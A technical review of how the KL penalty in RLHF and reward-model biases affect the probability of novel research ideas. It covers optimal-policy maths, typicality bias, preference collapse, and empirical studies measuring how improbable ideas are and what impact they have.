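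So forward KL removes most of the extra burden on extremely improbable ideas, at least at the optimum, but it doesn't guarantee variety. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that the forward-KL optimum is the same as the reverse-KL optimum for a transformed reward, which keeps replies in the same order but widens the differences near the top. The best-scoring idea therefore gains the most, and if its lead is large enough, the other ideas still end up with almost no probability.

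GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings, either a forward or a reverse KL penalty tends to concentrate the optimal policy on a single high-reward region (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, version published at ICLR 2026). They show that forward KL's reputation for covering all the likely outcomes of a target distribution doesn't carry over to the penalty, because maximising reward minus a forward KL penalty isn't the same as minimising the forward KL divergence to any fixed target.

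Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the choice of divergence. They argue that the field's focus on reverse KL has left alternatives largely unexamined as a remedy for models that improve on their first attempt but get worse over many attempts. Direct comparisons have given mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL significantly better, but used it to keep the policy near a modified version of the current policy rather than a fixed reference model. Neither comparison is strong evidence about research ideas, where variety may be more valuable than in mathematics problems with a single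 answer.

Some training runs reported as using the ordinary reverse KL penalty may unintentionally be closer to using forward KL, because GRPO's usual KL estimate is biased.

### Does the penalty favour the majority?

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the KL penalty causes RLHF-trained models to produce similar outputs and overweight majority opinions. In its main example, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. A reward model fitted to these preferences scores the popular answer 1.39 higher. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the popular answer 99.9999% of the time.

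The calculation is right, but it is odd to blame the penalty for the result. The example treats both answers as equally probable under the reference model, so the reference model has no influence on the outcome. The imbalance comes entirely from dividing the reward gap by a small β, and a stronger penalty would reduce it. At β = 1, the policy would reproduce the 80/20 split. With no penalty, the policy would always give the preferred answer even if the split were 51/49, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. A penalty with β = 0.1 would turn that split into about 60/40.

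Slocum and colleagues argue more convincingly that a single coefficient, β, sets both the penalty's bonus for variety and its bonus for familiar wording, so a developer can't strengthen one without the other. This matters for research ideas because the two complaints about the penalty require opposite changes. Raising β protects answers that score slightly lower than their rivals, but it also increases the reward lead an improbable idea needs to overtake a probable one. Lowering β helps the improbable idea if it scores highest, but makes the runners-up very unlikely. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two ideas that are equally probable under the reference model makes the better one about 10^43 times as likely.

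### Three meanings of "disproportionate"

Under the optimal policy, the penalty does not fall disproportionately on improbable ideas in the sense of making them rarer, relative to familiar ideas, than they were in the reference model. An improbable idea becomes relatively rarer only when it earns a lower reward than the familiar one, and the difference in reward is then the cause. A trained policy can still lose the rare idea, as happened in many runs where the choice was between 1 and 2, but the optimal policy does not require that loss.

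Stronger suppression could also mean that less probable ideas need a larger reward advantage over their competitors. The usual KL penalty has this effect, and the advantage needed grows with the logarithm of the idea's improbability. This applies equally to brilliant ideas and to the nonsense that developers want to keep out.

They could also mean that an improbable idea loses more than its merits justify. Whether it does depends on the reward. Suppose a judge gives 0.85 to a sound proposal that would fill a gap in an established field, and 0.95 to an equally sound one that might open a new field. At β = 0.05, the lead of 0.10 offsets a difference of 2 nats in log-probability under the reference model, so the bolder proposal becomes the more probable one only if the reference model makes the other less than about 7.4 times as probable. At β = 0.001, the same lead offsets 100 nats. But if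 the reward only checks that a proposal is sound, and both earn 1, the bolder one's greater importance isn't rewarded, and no value of β will improve its odds against the other.

The penalty holds back novel research only if good improbable ideas don't score far enough above probable ones to overcome it. If they do, the larger required lead does no harm, and it does some good if bad improbable ideas fall short. A critic therefore needs three numbers: how improbable the good ideas are, how far ahead they score, and β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, a 1-in-100-million idea can't become as probable as a 1-in-100 idea even with the largest possible lead, so the complaint is a serious one. At β = 0.001, it needs a lead of only 0.014, which could easily be smaller than the difference between two scores that the same judge gives the same proposal on different days.

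## What happens when the reward also favours familiar ideas?

The calculations so far assumed that the reward measures only how good an idea is. But a learned reward is trained to match human judgments, and people often like what is familiar. If the reward picks up some of that preference, an improbable idea is held back by a lower score as well as by the KL penalty.

### How the bias and the penalty combine

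Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The weight α is the reward a reply gains for each nat of log-probability under the reference model. In the formula for the optimal policy, this bonus contributes an extra factor of π_ref(y)^(α/β). Combining it with the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

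π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z

Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and equally good ideas keep the odds the reference model gives them. Any positive α makes those odds more lopsided. Suppose α is half of β, and the reference model makes a familiar idea 1,000 times as probable as an equally good unusual one. The exponent is then 1.5, and the odds become 1,000^1.5, or about 31,600 to 1.

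An unusual idea that is better can still catch up, but it needs a larger lead in true quality:

r_true(a) − r_true(b) = (α + β) log( π_ref(b) / π_ref(a) )

Each nat of improbability therefore costs an idea β through the penalty and α through its score.

The derivation uses one model as both the KL reference and the measure of typicality. In practice, the penalty usually refers to a fine-tuned model, while Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a raw pretrained one. With two different models, the optimal policy multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability by the pretrained model's probability raised to the power α/β, so the double disadvantage applies to ideas that are improbable under both models.

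### Evidence that people reward typical text

Detecting the bias requires responses that differ in typicality but not in quality. *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters score each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then tested whether the responses' probabilities under two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base, predicted which response the raters found more helpful.

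More typical responses were favoured. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, with standard errors of about 0.07. Each standard deviation of difference in log-probability multiplied the odds in favour of the more typical response by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. A second analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

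But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more helpful and more probable, and the analysis would count its advantage as typicality bias. A broader check in the same paper provides even weaker evidence. Across four preference datasets, one labelled by GPT-4, five pretrained models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, but models that simply gave better writing a higher probability would also beat chance.

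The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent 1 + α/β, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. If the reward is in log-odds and β is 0.1, the exponent is about 1.03, not the 6.7 we would get from using 0.57 directly. At β = 0.001 it is about 3.9. A bias of this size would therefore have little effect under a typical RLHF penalty but a large one under a very weak penalty.

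Most of the difference in probability between two long answers presumably comes from phrasing. Raters might mind unfamiliar ideas much more or much less than unfamiliar phrasing, and we can't tell which from HelpSteer.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would reproduce their preference for typical responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point, but also finds that outputs don't always narrow. Depending on the model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning can leave them more varied than the human-written text they should match.

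Other evidence suggests that variety is lost at the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. After alignment, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers had the same meaning. But DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs and has the same optimum as maximising reward minus a KL penalty. A loss of variety at that stage could therefore come from the preferences, the penalty or the optimisation.

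Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of asking for one. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did, so the trained models could still produce much of the variety that is missing when users make a single request.

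Most of that gain seems to come from asking for a list. On the paper's poem task, the average diversity score was 11.4 for a direct request, 18.3 for a plain list and 21.9 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage score was 87% when it had to state probabilities and 93% when it didn't.

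### Do judges of research share the bias?

The closest evidence on how people judge research ideas, rather than chatbot answers, comes from a grant competition that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran at a US medical school and reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. The competition asked for short proposals about endocrine-related disease that set out hypotheses and approaches rather than results. The organisers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

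The researchers measured each proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs among its standard medical keywords, assigned by a librarian, that had never appeared together in the published literature. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), after adjustment for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this effect. At low levels of novelty, scores rose as novelty increased.

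That estimate rests on only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the adjustments required data that existed only for applicants from the host university. Without the adjustments, the difference was 0.25 points (standard error 0.20). The experiment randomised who read each proposal but couldn't randomise how novel a proposal was, and Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

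Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, by about one point across the full range of distance, so a simple preference for the familiar doesn't explain all of their results either. The researchers suggest that experts see more of the flaws in work they know well, and that evaluators misread work that departs from the established literature. Whatever the reason, a reward model fitted to such scores would learn to score novel proposals lower.

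Citations are another possible source of reward. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant areas. By this measure, 89% of the papers had no novelty. They called the top 1% in each field "highly novel".

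Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than non-novel ones of being among the 1% most cited in their field, after adjustment for field, team size and number of references. They were also riskier, with 15% higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle 80%. Over periods shorter than three years they were less likely to be top-cited, and their later advantage came from citations in other fields. Even after 15 years, they had no significant advantage in citations from their own field. They also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average recent citations, was about 17% lower than that of journals publishing comparable papers.

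A reward based on early citations or the journal's standing would therefore underrate this kind of work, while one based on 15 years of citations from all fields would often score it highly. Researchers have already trained a model on preferences derived from citations, so the choice matters in practice. Even long-run citations could correct the bias only for ideas that somebody pursued and published.

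A later study found no such bias at journals. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including 20,538 manuscripts sent to *Cell* and *Cell Reports*. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic. An earlier version of the paper found that a leading life-sciences journal accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts at a rate 18.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, but it found no consistent effect at a middle-tier journal. Novel papers may still take longer to handle, as *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (Information Matters, 2022) reports from a study of about 700,000 publications.

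These findings can all be true, because journal reviewers see a finished project, with results that may show the unusual approach worked, whereas grant evaluators have to imagine the results. In the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy cautions that novel ideas may still face a disadvantage at earlier stages. A language model's research proposal is at such a stage, so the grant experiment is more relevant, though it covers only one competition in one area of medicine.

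The adjusted drop of 2.67 points on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the most novel proposal was 1,000 times less probable under a reference model than the least novel one, a difference of 6.9 nats. Then α would be about 0.043, and at β = 0.1 the exponent would be 1.43. With the unadjusted drop of 0.25 points, the exponent would be only 1.04. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, because nobody has measured how novelty in keywords or reference lists corresponds to probability under a language model.

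### Preference collapse

Even a perfectly fair judge wouldn't make the policy's proposals match expert opinion. Xiao and colleagues describe this problem in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) and call its extreme form preference collapse. Their argument assumes that the difference in reward between two replies exactly equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of giving one reply rather than the other are then those preference odds multiplied by the reference model's odds.

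Suppose β = 1, experts favour idea A over idea B by 60 to 40, and the reference model favours A by 99 to 1. The optimal policy then favours A by 1.5 × 99, or 148.5 to 1. Two-fifths of the experts prefer B, but the policy chooses B over A less than 1% of the time. If the reference model instead favours B by 99 to 1, the policy favours B by 66 to 1, against the experts' majority. The policy reproduces the 60/40 split only if the reference model assigns A and B equal probability.

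Changing β doesn't solve this in general. When the reference model and the experts both favour A, every positive β leaves the odds above 99 to 1. When they disagree, a β of about 0.081 gives 60/40, but another pair of ideas would need a different value. Xiao and colleagues show that a broad family of alternative divergences has the same problem, and that stopping training early reduces it but doesn't remove its cause.

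In their experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference for one of two random responses over the other was often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length explains much of this imbalance. The probability of a text shrinks with every token, so a longer response can be far less probable than a shorter one even when both express equally common ideas. The reference model's preferences therefore compare exact texts and may overstate the imbalance between ideas.

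The argument concerns a mismatch between two distributions and is easy to overstate. In the first example, B's share falls only from 1% to 0.67%. The reference model had already made B rare, and the experts' mild preference for A made it slightly rarer. Full collapse to 0% requires a reference model that gives B no probability.

Whether a 60/40 split is the right target depends on the model's task. It is reasonable for a model that simulates a survey, and perhaps for one that divides a field's effort among rival approaches. But if 60% of experts prefer A because A is slightly better, a model that must recommend a single idea should recommend A every time.

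Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences whatever the reference model is. When they applied the bonus to every possible reply, OPT-1.3B produced largely meaningless text, so they limited it to replies above a minimum probability under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The limited version treats moderately unusual replies more fairly but still applies the KL penalty to the most improbable ones.

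A later study, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), found a related failure in models that stand in for survey respondents. The models can describe how answers should be distributed, but their individual answers don't follow that distribution. The paper traces this to instruction tuning, which may involve much besides a KL penalty, so it doesn't confirm Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

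### What removing the penalty would change

Typicality bias comes from the judge, while the distortion in preference collapse comes from the reference model, and the two can add up. In the 60/40 example, a judge with α = 0.5 at β = 1 would raise the odds in favour of A from 148.5 to 1 to about 1,480 to 1. Removing the KL penalty would eliminate only the distortion from the reference model.

The table takes an unusual idea that is 1,000 times less probable than a familiar one, and a judge with α fixed at 0.05.

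| β | Exponent | Odds for the familiar idea at equal quality | Quality lead the unusual idea needs to draw level | Lead needed with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 31,600 to 1 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 million to 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 10^153 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| approaching 0 | grows without limit | familiar idea always wins | 0.35 | approaches 0 |

Weakening the penalty helps an unusual idea that is much better than its familiar rival. But it hurts one that is only equally good, because the biased reward scores the familiar idea higher, and a weaker penalty lets the policy favour the higher-scoring idea more strongly, even when the scores differ only slightly. With no penalty, the unusual idea must still be better by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 to overcome the bias, which is the difference between a middling proposal and an excellent one.

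A proof checker gives valid proofs the same reward whether they are strange or conventional, so this problem largely disappears where such a check exists. For proposals that need a learned judge, developers could test for the bias before training any policy. They would need to collect pairs of ideas that experts, after careful study, consider equally good, and check whether the reward model consistently scores the more probable one higher.

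## How improbable are real research ideas to a language model?

The examples so far used invented probabilities, such as 1 in 100 million. Real research ideas can look far less probable. A 2026 experiment measured a lower limit of about 1 in 10^21 on the probability that the best single model assigns to the core idea of a typical recent deep-learning paper. The implications for the KL penalty depend on the difference between the probability of an idea and the probability of a text.

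### One idea, many wordings

One idea can be worded in a vast number of ways. If a proposal has ten places where any of four phrases would do, it has 4^10, or about a million, equivalent wordings. The idea's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so it can be about a million times that of a typical wording. Real proposals have many more possible wordings, because a writer can also reorder, shorten or expand them.

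The KL divergence splits neatly into a part for ideas and a part for wording. Suppose every reply y expresses one idea, i. The policy's probability for the reply is π(i), its total for all wordings of the idea, multiplied by π(y given i), the chance of that wording once the idea is settled. The reference model's probability factors in the same way. Taking the log-ratio turns the products into sums, and averaging over the policy's replies gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

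KL over texts = KL over ideas + Σ π(i) · KL( wordings of i under π ‖ wordings of i under π_ref )

The last term is never negative, so the divergence over ideas is at most the divergence over texts. Suppose the reference model proposes an idea in 1 reply out of 1,000, and each of a million wordings is equally likely. A policy that always proposes this idea, with the wordings still equally likely, has a divergence of 6.9 nats over texts. If the policy always uses the same wording instead, the divergence is 20.7 nats, and the extra 13.8 nats come only from the wording.

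In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) apply this rule to replies grouped by the choice they express. If the reward ignores wording, changing the mix of wordings within a group increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference model's mix of wordings within each group, so the second term is zero and the usual formula for the optimal policy applies directly to the groups.

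Actual rewards often depend on style and length, and training can also narrow the phrasing needlessly, so part of the penalty falls on changes in wording. The KL divergence measured in a training run is therefore only an upper limit on how far the policy's ideas have moved, and the policy could use much of its KL budget on changes in style.

Song and Zhu tested the grouped formula on Qwen3.5-9B. In one task the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other it moved among 12 steps of a physics problem. The correlations between predicted and measured changes in the probability of each choice were 0.76 and 0.89. Fitting the results required an effective β a little over three times the nominal one, which the researchers attribute to training that stopped short of the optimum. All the choices were common enough to sample, so the experiment doesn't test the formula on very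 rare ideas.

### Measuring an idea's probability with a guessing game

A probability of 1 in 10^21 is too small to estimate by sampling and counting. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) estimates such probabilities with a version of Twenty Questions. The model under test, called the generator, tries to arrive at the idea of a paper it hasn't seen. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper.

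In each round, the generator writes a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to every answer. The guide picks an answer, which adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the generator assigned to it. In the paper's stylised example, the target is ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. One question is about the research area, and the generator gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, so that answer adds 1.74 bits. After three answers totalling 7.38 bits, the generator proposes the right idea.

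A judge model then compares the proposal with the summary. If the judge accepts a proposal in only some evaluations, the total number of bits increases. For example, it increases by 0.58 bits if the judge accepts the proposal in two out of three evaluations.

The total number of bits, K, gives a lower limit on the probability that the generator would find the idea unaided. If the generator played alone and drew each answer at random using its own stated probabilities, its chance of drawing exactly the guide's answers would be the product of their probabilities, which is 2^−(the answers' total bits). Once the judge's acceptance rate is included, the generator's probability of reaching an accepted idea is at least 2^−K. When the game itself involves chance, the limit is the average of 2^−K over guided runs.

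K equals the negative log-probability of the text in the special case where every question is "what is the next token?" and the judge accepts only an exact copy. In the full game, the generator can ask about broader things, such as the field or the mechanism, and the judge accepts any wording of the result.

### What the game found

The main test used 87 papers that topped Hugging Face Daily Papers, a selection of AI research, between May and September 2026. Wen and colleagues screened the papers by checking whether models could recall their contents from the titles. They tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

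Two standards determined whether a proposal matched. The Directional judge required a concrete, plausible idea with the same research direction and type of contribution. The Essence judge also required the same central object and the same defining mechanism or organising principle.

Under the Essence judge, the median improbability was 69.9 bits for Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5, 71.6 for Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3. An ensemble that picks Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Astra at random had a median of 55.8 bits, because the models did well on different papers. Under the Directional judge, Opus 5 had the lowest single-model median, about 47.5 bits.

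Encoding a summary word for word takes far more bits. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147, about 11 times as many as under the Essence judge. The difference reflects both wording and details in the summaries that the judge didn't require. For example, the judge accepted a proposal as matching SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents, even though the proposal didn't give the library's name or mention that it creates skills from GitHub repositories. The number of bits needed under the Essence judge also showed no significant correlation with the length of the summary or the paper, which suggests that it doesn't mostly measure text.

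But an idea can be improbable because it has many parts, even if each is ordinary, so improbability doesn't measure novelty alone. Reports that combine many techniques were among the least probable targets, and no model matched the report on Kimi K3, a large language model, even under the looser judge.

### The same base model at two costs

GLM 5.3 and its predecessor, GLM 5.2, share a pretrained base model, and every gain came from post-training, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). On a separate set of 40 papers, under the Directional judge, the median improbability fell from 100.6 bits with GLM 5.2 to 53.4 bits with GLM 5.3. If both figures were exact, the typical idea would have become about 160 trillion times as probable without any change to the base model.

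Part of the improvement may be real progress at generating ideas. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Z.ai as saying that it designed the new training tasks around how engineering and research work happens in practice. Such training could plausibly make research ideas more probable to the model.

But GLM 5.3 may just be better at the game, which requires many rounds of keeping notes, asking useful questions and assigning sensible probabilities. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of agents working at a command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The set-up can also change a single model's result a great deal. Astra's median on the same 40 papers was 69.9 bits in an early configuration and 53.1 in one that kept its reasoning history and submitted eight candidate ideas at a time. A model that plays badly can therefore need many bits even if the ideas themselves are not so improbable.

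Newer knowledge is another possible explanation. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists GLM 5.3's knowledge cutoff and new training data as undisclosed. The model recalled little when given the 40 papers' titles, scoring 9.9 out of 100 on average, so it probably did not memorise the papers themselves, but it could have learned from related work that appeared shortly before them.

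The comparison covers a whole post-training recipe, so it can't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. It does show that pretraining alone doesn't determine an idea's measured probability, so the choice of reference model could matter as much as β.

### What the penalty charges

A surprisal of 69.9 bits is 48.5 nats. By the rule for reward leads, an idea this improbable needs a lead of 48.5β to become as likely as a reply that the reference model is nearly certain to give. That lead is 2.4 at β = 0.05 and 0.05 at β = 0.001. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lead can't exceed 1, so it is too small whenever β is above about 0.021.

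If the policy assigns half of its probability to the idea and keeps everything else in its original proportions, the divergence is 0.5 × 48.5 − 0.69, or about 23.5 nats. The penalty is then 1.2 units of reward at β = 0.05 and 0.024 at β = 0.001. The table gives the same calculation for other measured medians.

| Target and model | Bits | Nats | Lead needed, β = 0.05 | Lead needed, β = 0.001 | Divergence at half the probability, nats |
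|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction, Opus 5 | 47.5 | 32.9 | 1.65 | 0.033 | 15.8 |
| Essence, ensemble | 55.8 | 38.7 | 1.93 | 0.039 | 18.6 |
| Essence, Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 48.5 | 2.42 | 0.048 | 23.5 |
| Essence, GLM 5.3 | 102.4 | 71.0 | 3.55 | 0.071 | 34.8 |
| Exact summary, GLM 5.3 | 1,147 | 795 | 39.8 | 0.80 | 397 |

The last row shows that the log-probability of a written summary can badly overstate how improbable its idea is. Using it would imply that even a penalty with β = 0.001 requires a lead of 0.80, whereas the same model gives 0.071 for the idea itself.

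These leads also assume that the competing reply is nearly certain. Only a vague reply to a request for research ideas, such as "study how to make models more efficient", could be that probable. A familiar proposal with an equally specific mechanism is improbable too. If it had a surprisal of 50 bits, the 69.9-bit idea would be only a million times less probable, and the lead it needs at β = 0.05 would fall from 2.4 to 0.69.

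Nobody has measured how improbable conventional and unconventional proposals are to a language model when they are matched for detail. The spread among the 87 papers gives some idea of how large the differences can be. Fable 5.1 needed 69.9 bits to cover half of the papers and 104.3 bits to cover 80% of them. To offset that difference, an idea at 104.3 bits would need a reward 1.19 higher than one at 69.9 bits at β = 0.05, and 0.024 higher at β = 0.001.

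### Why these are upper estimates

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability that an unaided generator reaches the idea, and the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher than 2^−K. The bound counts only the route that the guide found, but the generator could also reach the idea through other questions and answers. The guide also sometimes chooses badly, and the researchers wrote the question-asking instructions by trial and error and capped the spending on each paper. A better guide or better questions would lower K without changing the model, as Astra's results suggest.

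Other errors could make ideas look more probable than they are. A lenient judge would do this, and Wen and colleagues did see vague phrasing in some proposals. Knowledge of the target papers would do it too. The published memorisation check lists Fable 5, not Fable 5.1. However, the ensemble's improbability estimates showed no trend over the four months of test papers, as they might have if the models had been trained on the earlier ones.

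The limit also applies to a model working inside this set-up, which supplies a map of deep learning with 3,035 topics and a list of 11 contribution types. A model given only a plain request for a research idea has neither, and might be more or less likely to produce the target.

All five generators are heavily post-trained, so we can't infer from their probabilities what a raw pretrained model would assign. This is less of a problem for RLHF, where the reference model is usually a fine-tuned one. Model size is a bigger concern, because much of the research on KL penalties uses models with a few billion parameters, which would presumably give most of these ideas a lower probability than Fable 5.1 does.

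### One improbable target among many good ideas

Good new ideas can be probable as a group even when each one is improbable. Language models routinely write competent prose, although any particular page of it is extremely improbable. Wen and colleagues make the same comparison and warn against treating their figures as a threshold for useful research.

Suppose 1% of the reference model's proposals are both new and good, though each might be extremely improbable on its own. A policy that gave only these proposals, in their original proportions, would have a divergence from the reference model of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.23, much less than the 2.4 for a policy that always gave the same idea, with a surprisal of 69.9 bits.

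The complaint about the penalty is therefore strongest when only a few specific ideas would be useful. A laboratory that wants any promising project can draw on the whole group, but a field stuck on one problem may need one particular mechanism. If the reference model assigns that mechanism a very low probability, the group's total probability doesn't help. The share of proposals that are both new and good is also unknown. The game measures whether a model can reach an idea that somebody published, not whether it can identify which of its ideas would work.

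### How a prompt changes the price

The policy and the reference model both condition on the prompt, so information in the prompt can make an idea more probable without changing β. For 74 papers on which Opus 5 passed the Essence judge, Wen and colleagues report an average of 72.2 bits. Identifying the field took 11.6 bits, the type of contribution 3.5 and missing keywords 43.7. The other 13.4 went to other questions, corrections, submissions and retries.

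If a prompt stated some of these facts, the idea's cost should fall by roughly the matching amount.

| What the prompt states | Bits left | Nats left | Lead over a near-certain reply, β = 0.05 | Lead at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 72.2 | 50.0 | 2.50 | 0.050 |
| Field and type of contribution | 57.1 | 39.6 | 1.98 | 0.040 |
| Field, type and keywords | 13.4 | 9.3 | 0.47 | 0.009 |

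These savings are approximate because the set-up gives the topics at each level of its map equal probability, so the 11.6 bits partly reflect the map's design rather than the model's expectations. Still, a user can easily name the field, but one who can supply the keywords may already have most of the idea. Wen and colleagues note that the missing concepts were typically outside the models' initial guesses.

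Yang and Bing (2026) explain in *MOOSE-Star* why a few concepts can account for so much. They describe a hypothesis as a research background combined with several "inspirations" from earlier work. For example, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, combines multilayer logistic regression with the chain rule from calculus. The probability of a hypothesis given its background is then approximately the product, over all its inspirations, of the chance of finding each one and the chance of combining it correctly with what came before.

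Choosing three inspirations in order from a literature of 10 million papers gives 10^21 possible sequences. Under a uniform guess, each sequence has a surprisal of 69.8 bits, which happens to be almost exactly Fable 5.1's median. A real model doesn't guess uniformly, but the uniform case illustrates how much a prompt can contribute. Naming one of the three papers in the prompt removes up to 23.3 bits. Providing a list of 50 papers that includes all three lowers the surprisal of a uniform choice to 16.9 bits.

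In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this. They gave seven frontier models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that a paper cited and asked for five hypotheses. Across 643 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, between 3.4% and 15.0% of the hypotheses matched the paper's idea, depending on the model and field. The best model averaged 13.3%. If a single paper had that match rate, its idea would have a surprisal of 2.9 bits.

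This result can't be compared directly with the 69.9 bits, because the papers and judges differ and because an average match rate can come from a minority of easy papers while the median paper is almost never matched. A bibliography is also an unusually strong hint, since the people who chose the references already had the idea. Even so, the result suggests that an idea with a tiny probability under an open-ended prompt can be fairly likely when the prompt includes the work it builds on, in which case the KL penalty would do little to suppress it.

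### Do improbable ideas have more value?

The KL penalty's greater effect on improbable ideas would matter little if they were no better than probable ones. The 87 papers are too recent to show whether ideas the model finds less probable become more influential, so the evidence comes from other measures of improbability.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, trained a statistical model on earlier publications to predict which topics and sources researchers would combine next. Their data covered about 19.9 million biomedical articles, 541,000 physics articles and 6.5 million patents. They called a paper surprising if the model gave a low probability to its combination of subject keywords ("content") or cited journals ("context").

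Biomedical papers with the most surprising content were twice as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10% for their year. Those with the most surprising context were four times as likely. Papers that were highly surprising in both respects were about five times as likely, and nearly half of them reached the top 10%. Papers that won Nobel prizes, however, had high content surprise but below-average context surprise, perhaps because prize committees belong to particular disciplines.

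These are all published papers, though, and the relationship could be much weaker among raw proposals.

A language model's probabilities give a more direct measure. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five open models to measure the perplexity of abstracts from more than 2 million papers that appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher value means less probable text.

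In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Short-term citations fell sharply at the highest levels of perplexity. Award-winning conference papers had higher perplexity than others, and reviewers of high-perplexity papers disagreed more and used more uncertain language. Perplexity was very weakly linked to average quality, with correlations of about 0.03 or more with conference ratings. It seems to predict how widely a paper's reception will vary better than it predicts how good the paper is.

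The pattern reversed in the arts and humanities, where high-perplexity papers were less common in prestigious journals and more common in the least prestigious ones. The relationship between improbability and recognition therefore depends on the field as well as on the idea.

Zhang and Evans argue that perplexity reflects ideas and not just phrasing. When they replaced words in abstracts with synonyms, perplexity settled within half a standard deviation of its original value. The test is limited because swapping synonyms keeps the sentence structure and most of the technical terms. It also doesn't add up the probabilities of the many ways to word an idea, so perplexity still measures how probable a text is rather than how probable the idea is.

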